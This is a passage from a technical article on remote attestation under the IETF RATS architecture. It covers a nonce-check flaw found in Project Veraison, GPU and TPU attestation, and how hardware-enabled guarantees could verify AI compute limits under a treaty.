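3. It copies 9f2c… into the record's digest field and "SHA-256" into the algorithm field beside it.
4. It adds the public key that signed the certificate, and the keys of all the certificates above it, to a list of authorities.
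5. It looks for a CoRIM Reference Value for the same vendor, model and layer, and compares the digests.

The manufacturer can use the list of authorities to attach conditions to its statements. For example, an Endorsement could apply to every card whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer's main key, or only to cards certified by one particular key lower in the chain.

If the card sends concise evidence instead, the Verifier copies the component description and the measurement almost unchanged, because CoRIM uses the same structures. If concise evidence points to an SPDM block, the Verifier puts the digest from that block in the same field. The manufacturer can then publish one Reference Value for all three routes, provided that each describes the card in the same way, since even a different spelling of the vendor's name would prevent a match.

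Version 02 of the draft appears to contain errors that would matter in a product. A value of 1 in DICE's debug flag means debugging is on, but the conversion turns it into "is-debug = FALSE". A Verifier that implemented the text literally could record a card with debugging on as having it off. Most of the neighbouring flags have negative names, such as notSecure, and need reversing, so this is probably a slip. The recovery flag has the same problem. For SPDM, D'Amato and colleagues say that a leading bit of 0 marks a digest, but then have the Verifier copy blocks with a leading bit of 1 into the digest field. The group posted version 03 on 30 October 2026, and implementers should check these points against it.

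The conversion also covers only some of the Evidence in use. AMD's and Intel's protected environments have their own formats, and a Verifier needs separate code to read each one. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026) points out that this code handles data an attacker may control, so a bug in support for one platform can compromise the Verifier for every platform.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose that the Attester identify a small program that can read its Evidence. The Verifier runs the program in a sandbox, which limits the damage from a bug, and includes the program's hash in the result. In their tests, the added delay for AMD's format fell below 3 milliseconds when the host running the sandbox accelerated the cryptography. But somebody still has to approve each program. They assume that approved programs interpret Evidence correctly, and a sandbox would not catch a program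 that misinterpreted it.

### The same Evidence can get different verdicts

The IETF-approved RATS charter excludes formats for appraisal policies. Suppose 9f2c… belongs to a genuine firmware release with security version 4, and the manufacturer has since fixed a vulnerability in version 5. One Verifier's policy accepts any genuine release, while another's requires version 5 or later. Given identical Evidence and CoRIM files, the first Verifier approves the card and the second rejects it, although both have followed every IETF format correctly.

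This is partly intentional, since a bank may reasonably want stricter rules than a games company. However, an operator who changes Verifier software may have to rewrite the policy, and a Relying Party cannot tell from the word "affirming" which rules the card passed. EAR can include an identifier for the policy, which helps an auditor who has access to the policy but doesn't show anyone else what it requires.

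Results on the common scale can still be misread. Project Veraison is an open-source Verifier that serves as a reference implementation of the RATS architecture. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, 2026) describes submitting a TPM quote with an unexpected register value to Veraison. Veraison rated the device contraindicated overall but gave its software a score of 33, which falls in the warning band of 32 to 95. A Relying Party that read only the software score and tolerated warnings would have accepted the device despite its overall rating.

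### The missing nonce check in Project Veraison

Veraison handles each kind of Evidence with a separate module, which it calls a scheme. Sokolov's main finding is that the scheme for one TPM format, tpm-enacttrust, omitted the second of the four TPM checks. It checked the signature and compared the register digest with the Reference Value, but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one Veraison had issued, so an old quote from a healthy machine could still receive an affirming result.

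The omission was easy to miss because Veraison copied its own nonce into the signed result. This showed only which nonce Veraison had sent, but a reader could reasonably take it as proof that the Evidence was fresh.

Sokolov ran the test on a software emulation of a TPM, which limits what the work can show about hardware security. The finding still holds, because the fault was in the Verifier's code and a physical TPM would have produced the same result. The evidence for a second scheme, parsec-tpm, is weaker because Sokolov found the same omission by reading the source code, without running a test. Three schemes for other platforms, including Arm's and AMD's, did compare the nonce, so the architecture was not at fault. Veraison left the check to each scheme, and the two TPM schemes omitted it.

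In Sokolov's two-part fix, the scheme passes the quote's nonce to Veraison's policy engine, and a policy compares it with the expected nonce. With both parts in place, the same quote received an affirming result in its own session and a contraindicated result when Sokolov resubmitted it in a later session.

Sokolov reported the problem to the project on 28 June 2026, before publishing. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that exposes the nonce and adds tests for reused quotes, and a maintainer approved it. The change does not include the policy that makes the comparison, so according to Sokolov, an operator who relies on this scheme would still have to add one.

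## Using the architecture to verify AI hardware

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Some of these chips can already act as Attesters, and cloud customers use this to check that a rented machine will keep their data private. Researchers in AI governance want similar mechanisms that would let a regulator or a foreign government check how owners use their chips, which is a harder task.

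### NVIDIA's roles in GPU attestation

NVIDIA's guide to its networking products, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, uses the RATS terms and names NVIDIA as both Endorser and Reference Value Provider. NVIDIA's GPU documentation describes services by product name, but they fit the same roles.

| Role | Holder in GPU attestation |
|---|---|
| Attester | The GPU, whose measurements the customer's software collects through NVIDIA's driver |
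| Endorser | NVIDIA, which certifies the GPU's signing key |
| Reference Value Provider | NVIDIA, through its Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service |
| Verifier | The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), or a local verifier that the customer runs |
| Relying Party | The customer, or a key server acting for the customer |

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the procedure. The customer's software collects Evidence from the GPU. The Verifier fetches the signed expected values, checks with another NVIDIA service that the signing certificate is still valid, and compares the values with the Evidence. NRAS returns a signed result in the EAT format. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result covers the driver, the firmware that starts the card, the hardware model and the nonce.

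A customer who uses NRAS therefore relies on NVIDIA for the chip, the expected values and the verdict. A customer who runs the local verifier still relies on NVIDIA for the chip and the expected values. Customers can also run Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker, but NVIDIA instructs them to configure it to use NRAS for GPU Evidence. For machines that combine Intel processors with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel describes "two independent verifiers", its own Trust Authority and NRAS. They are independent of each other, but each belongs to a company that made part of the machine.

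This concentration matters little to most customers, who have to trust NVIDIA's hardware anyway. If NVIDIA built a chip that signed false measurements, an outside Verifier would probably not notice. An outside Verifier would still protect against errors at NRAS and limit what NVIDIA learns. According to the NRAS privacy notice, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity.

### Google's confidential TPU

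Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It announced the TPU 8tx on 9 November 2026 (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page says the 8tx is designed for "secure and confidential inference", which means running trained models on private data. The host processors come from AMD, which calls the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*).

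According to AMD's account in TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's security technology checks each TPU's identity and configuration before giving it direct access to protected memory. In RATS terms, the AMD host appears to act as both Verifier and Relying Party for the TPU, while AMD is the natural Endorser for the host. Google had not published important security details by mid-November, so it is unclear who endorses the TPU and who runs the Verifier that a remote customer would use.

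Splitting the roles between two companies gives customers some protection, because Google alone cannot vouch for the whole machine. This will matter more as TPUs are installed outside Google's facilities. Google plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centres, where a model's owner would depend on attestation to protect the model from whoever operates the machine.

### How AI verification proposals describe the problem

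*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so it can inspect the data and instructions that pass through. It signs claims about what the AI chip has done and can block forbidden uses. The system, called a flexHEG, could show other states how much computation went into a model, how the model scored on a test, or roughly where a chip is.

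The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), turns this into 25 engineering requirements. AI developers would prove facts about past workloads to auditors or treaty partners and make binding promises about future ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats flexHEGs as a possible basis for international limits on computing power, training data and model design. It also recommends pursuing simpler licensing mechanisms in parallel.

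*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) applies TPM attestation to AI agents, which are programs that use a model to take actions such as sending messages or making payments. An agent's software can keep a signed log of its actions, but an operator who secretly swapped the model could still produce a log with valid signatures. Sokolov therefore combines a hash of the action's outcome with a fresh nonce and has a TPM sign them in a quote. One of the TPM's registers holds a measurement that stands for the model. A reviewer can then check whether the outcome came from the platform that the operator claimed to run.

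In Sokolov's test, the Verifier accepted a fresh quote from a good platform, flagged a changed model measurement, rejected an old quote, and rejected a forged outcome attached to a valid quote. The test used a software-emulated TPM and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash. It shows that the messages work together, but it provides no evidence about the security of real hardware.

| Proposal | What the owner or operator proves | To whom | Terms used |
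|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and colleagues | Training compute, test results, chip location | Other states or regulators | Its own |
| Petrie and Aarne | Past and future workloads | Auditors or treaty partners | Its own |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | Compliance with limits on AI development | International governance bodies | Its own |
| Sokolov | The platform and model behind an agent's action | A reviewer | RATS roles |

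Of the four proposals, only Sokolov's describes its design in the terms of RFC 9334. This comparison covers the terms used in the designs, not every citation, and four proposals are a small sample. The other three share the basic ideas. Petrie and colleagues compare their encryption to existing confidential computing, and Petrie and Aarne discuss protected environments with a hardware root of trust.

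Petrie and colleagues write that a flexHEG could "act as a trusted third party" between states that trust no common inspector. In RATS terms, the device is an Attester, and someone still has to endorse its key and appraise its Evidence. They see this problem, since they demand open designs and a monitored supply chain, but the phrase "trusted third party" makes it easy to overlook.

Industry is building related tools. According to Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, AMD, Intel, Microsoft, TII and the confidential computing company OPAQUE developed TRACE, an open standard for runtime evidence about AI agents, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reported that OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest keeps a model encrypted until the receiving machine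 attests that it meets the developer's conditions.

### A training limit in RATS roles

Suppose several states agree that nobody may train a model using more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and a treaty body checks compliance using flexHEGs. The roles might be as follows:

| Role | Holder |
|---|---|
| Attester | Each sealed device, in which the guarantee processor measures the AI chip's work |
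| Endorser | The maker of the guarantee processor and enclosure |
| Reference Value Provider | The publisher of the open-source firmware |
| Verifier | To be agreed |
| Verifier Owner | To be agreed |
| Relying Party | The treaty body |
| Relying Party Owner | The member states |

A check would proceed in five steps:

1. The treaty body sends a nonce to the data centre.
2. Each guarantee processor signs the nonce, a measurement of its own firmware and its count of operations for the training run.
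3. A lead Attester collects this Evidence and sends it to the Verifier.
4. The Verifier checks the signatures and firmware, adds up the counts, and reports only whether the total is below the limit.
5. The treaty body decides whether to accept the result, ask questions or send inspectors.

The count is meaningful only if the Verifier knows which program produced it, so the firmware measurement is essential. If the firmware is open source and the same source code always compiles to an identical file, every state can calculate the expected hash itself and need not trust the Reference Value Provider.

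### Who runs the Verifier and sets its policy

*Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) points out that under RFC 9334, trust in a Verifier is an arrangement between two parties. The architecture has no procedure for several parties that distrust one another to agree on which Verifiers to accept. An individual IETF draft sketches shared registries for this purpose but does not specify a protocol or how to govern the registries.

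The treaty body could use a chipmaker's service such as NRAS, but that would give one company, and potentially its government, control of the verdict. Each state could instead run its own Verifier on the same Evidence. A dishonest verdict would then stand out, but every state would see the number and identities of its rivals' chips, which few governments would want to reveal.

A jointly designed Verifier inside a protected environment could hide those details and release only the verdict. Every state could read its code, and the Verifier could attest that it was running that code. This seems the most promising of the three arrangements. But a chipmaker would have to endorse the Verifier's hardware, so the states would still have to agree on an Endorser.

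The states would also have to agree on how to approve changes to the Verifier's policy. Petrie and Aarne want a flexHEG to accept an update only if enough pre-selected stakeholders approve it, and the states could apply the same rule to the policy. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive an update regularly, for example every three months. If every state had a veto, one state could shut down everyone's chips by withholding its approval. Letting a simple majority approve updates would allow it to impose new rules on the minority.

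Experience in the cloud suggests that whoever operates the machines tends to take over other roles. *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt et al., 2025) used the RATS roles to analyse confidential virtual machines, which are rented machines whose memory the cloud provider should not be able to read. It found that all the major providers kept control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervened in the attestation process itself. Customers often have to rely on the provider for attestation, although the technology is meant to make trust in the provider unnecessary.

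AMD processors can sign their reports with a key specific to the chip or with one derived from a secret that AMD keeps for a particular cloud provider. Reports signed with the provider's key identify the provider instead of the chip, which makes it easier to move work between machines. A treaty would have to require chip-specific keys if its enforcement body wanted to count chips.

Cloud customers accept these arrangements partly for convenience, and a treaty could prohibit them, so the study does not rule out independent verification. It shows that adopting the RATS roles will not keep those roles with separate parties unless somebody enforces the separation.

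### Whether a rival would accept the chipmaker as Endorser

Whether a country can trust a chipmaker's Endorsements depends on where the chips are. Suppose an American company makes chips for data centres in the United States and China. When the United States checks the Chinese data centres, it can probably accept the company's Endorsements, because the company has little reason to help China cheat. But China might refuse to install the chips, for fear of hidden surveillance or a remote off switch.

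When China checks the American data centres, the Endorsements are much less convincing. The American government could press the company to certify a signing key stored on an ordinary computer, and whoever held that key could sign any count of operations. The United States would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese chipmaker's Endorsements of chips in China. An inspecting state should not rely solely on an Endorser that the inspected state can control.

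Publishing the chip's design would ease fears of hidden functions, but it would not show that the factory built that design or created the key inside the device. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the supply chain secured and monitored to the satisfaction of all parties. RATS allows several organisations to act as Endorsers, so the Verifier's policy could require two Endorsements for each device, one from each side's factory inspectors. The main difficulty is persuading rival states to admit each other's inspectors to their most advanced factories.

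### What valid Evidence leaves out

According to NVIDIA, GPU attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and "running authentic NVIDIA firmware". The firmware's hash is the same whether the GPU trains a permitted model or a forbidden one. To determine what a training run computed, a Verifier needs claims from a component that monitored the run, such as a guarantee processor.

Even a combined result for several chips may not suit a large training run. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a shared result format for an Intel-based virtual machine with one or more NVIDIA GPUs. The draft, written by staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, assumes that the hardware stays the same after setup and that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with one another. Those assumptions suit a customer who wants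 to release a decryption key to one machine. But large training runs spread a model over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange data, so a treaty body would need a different format.

Unregistered chips send no Evidence, so attestation cannot reveal them. If a state has 90,000 registered chips and 20,000 secret ones, it can submit flawless Evidence for the registered chips while training a forbidden model on the secret ones. The treaty body would therefore need a complete register from another source, such as sales records or inspections. Petrie and Aarne note that few companies make the specialised chips, which should make such a register easier to compile.

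Existing chips also lack guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts serious work. If one started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the others between 2030 and 2034. Adding parts to existing machines would be quicker, but an attacker could detach those parts more easily than built-in hardware. Firmware and software changes would be quicker still, but would depend on whatever security the chips already have.

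### When the chip's owner is the adversary

In ordinary cloud computing, an attacker usually has to break into the data centre or bribe someone who works there. Under a treaty, the suspect may own the building, employ the guards and have years to tamper with the hardware. A state that extracted one signing key could sign false counts on another computer without the Verifier noticing. Pogorelec notes the same limit in the Weight Custody Manifest. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this problem and refers readers to the research on physical attacks.

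According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the TEE.fail, Wiretap.fail and BadRAM attacks have exploited weaknesses of this kind in practice.

Petrie and Aarne consider an enclosure that visibly shows any tampering sufficient for claims about the past, because a state could not open many devices without inspectors noticing. This works only if inspectors visit. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can extract the key, since visible tampering will not deter a state that has decided to break the treaty openly.

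Chip location shows how much depends on the key. A trusted server can send a chip a nonce and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light,

distance ≤ *c* × *t* / 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the signer is at most 1,500 km away. Forwarding the nonce to a more distant chip would only add delay. But if the owner has copied the key to a computer near the server, the chip could be on another continent.

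*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving that a cloud machine belongs to a trustworthy organisation whose premises make physical attacks infeasible. That would reassure a hospital renting servers from a reputable provider, but not a treaty body, because the organisation that controls the premises is the one under suspicion.

The connection that carries the Evidence also needs protection. Several protocols combine attestation with TLS, the encryption that secures websites. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) found through formal analysis that an attacker could divert such a connection to a different server. SC Media UK reported the finding to a wider audience in July 2026, in *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*.

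Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, replied in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw was genuine but lay in "a particular protocol construction", not in the hardware or in attestation itself. Anjuna has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is correct, and engineers can redesign a protocol without replacing chips. This is less reassuring for treaties, because the diversion attack requires access to some machine's attestation key, and a state that owns thousands of machines has many chances to obtain one.

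The IETF's SEAT working group is designing attested connections that should resist such attacks. Sardar (2026) describes the group as the first in the IETF with formal analysis written into its charter. The group's draft goals, edited by Mihalcea, require attestation to supplement the usual check of a server's identity instead of replacing it. One use case is AI governance, in which a governance body verifies Evidence about autonomous agents.

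The draft also calls for tying Evidence to an identifier that the infrastructure provider assigns to each machine, so that an attacker cannot substitute another machine. This protects a customer who trusts the provider to assign identifiers honestly. If the provider is being inspected, the treaty body would have to assign the identifiers itself and check that each one stayed with the right chip.
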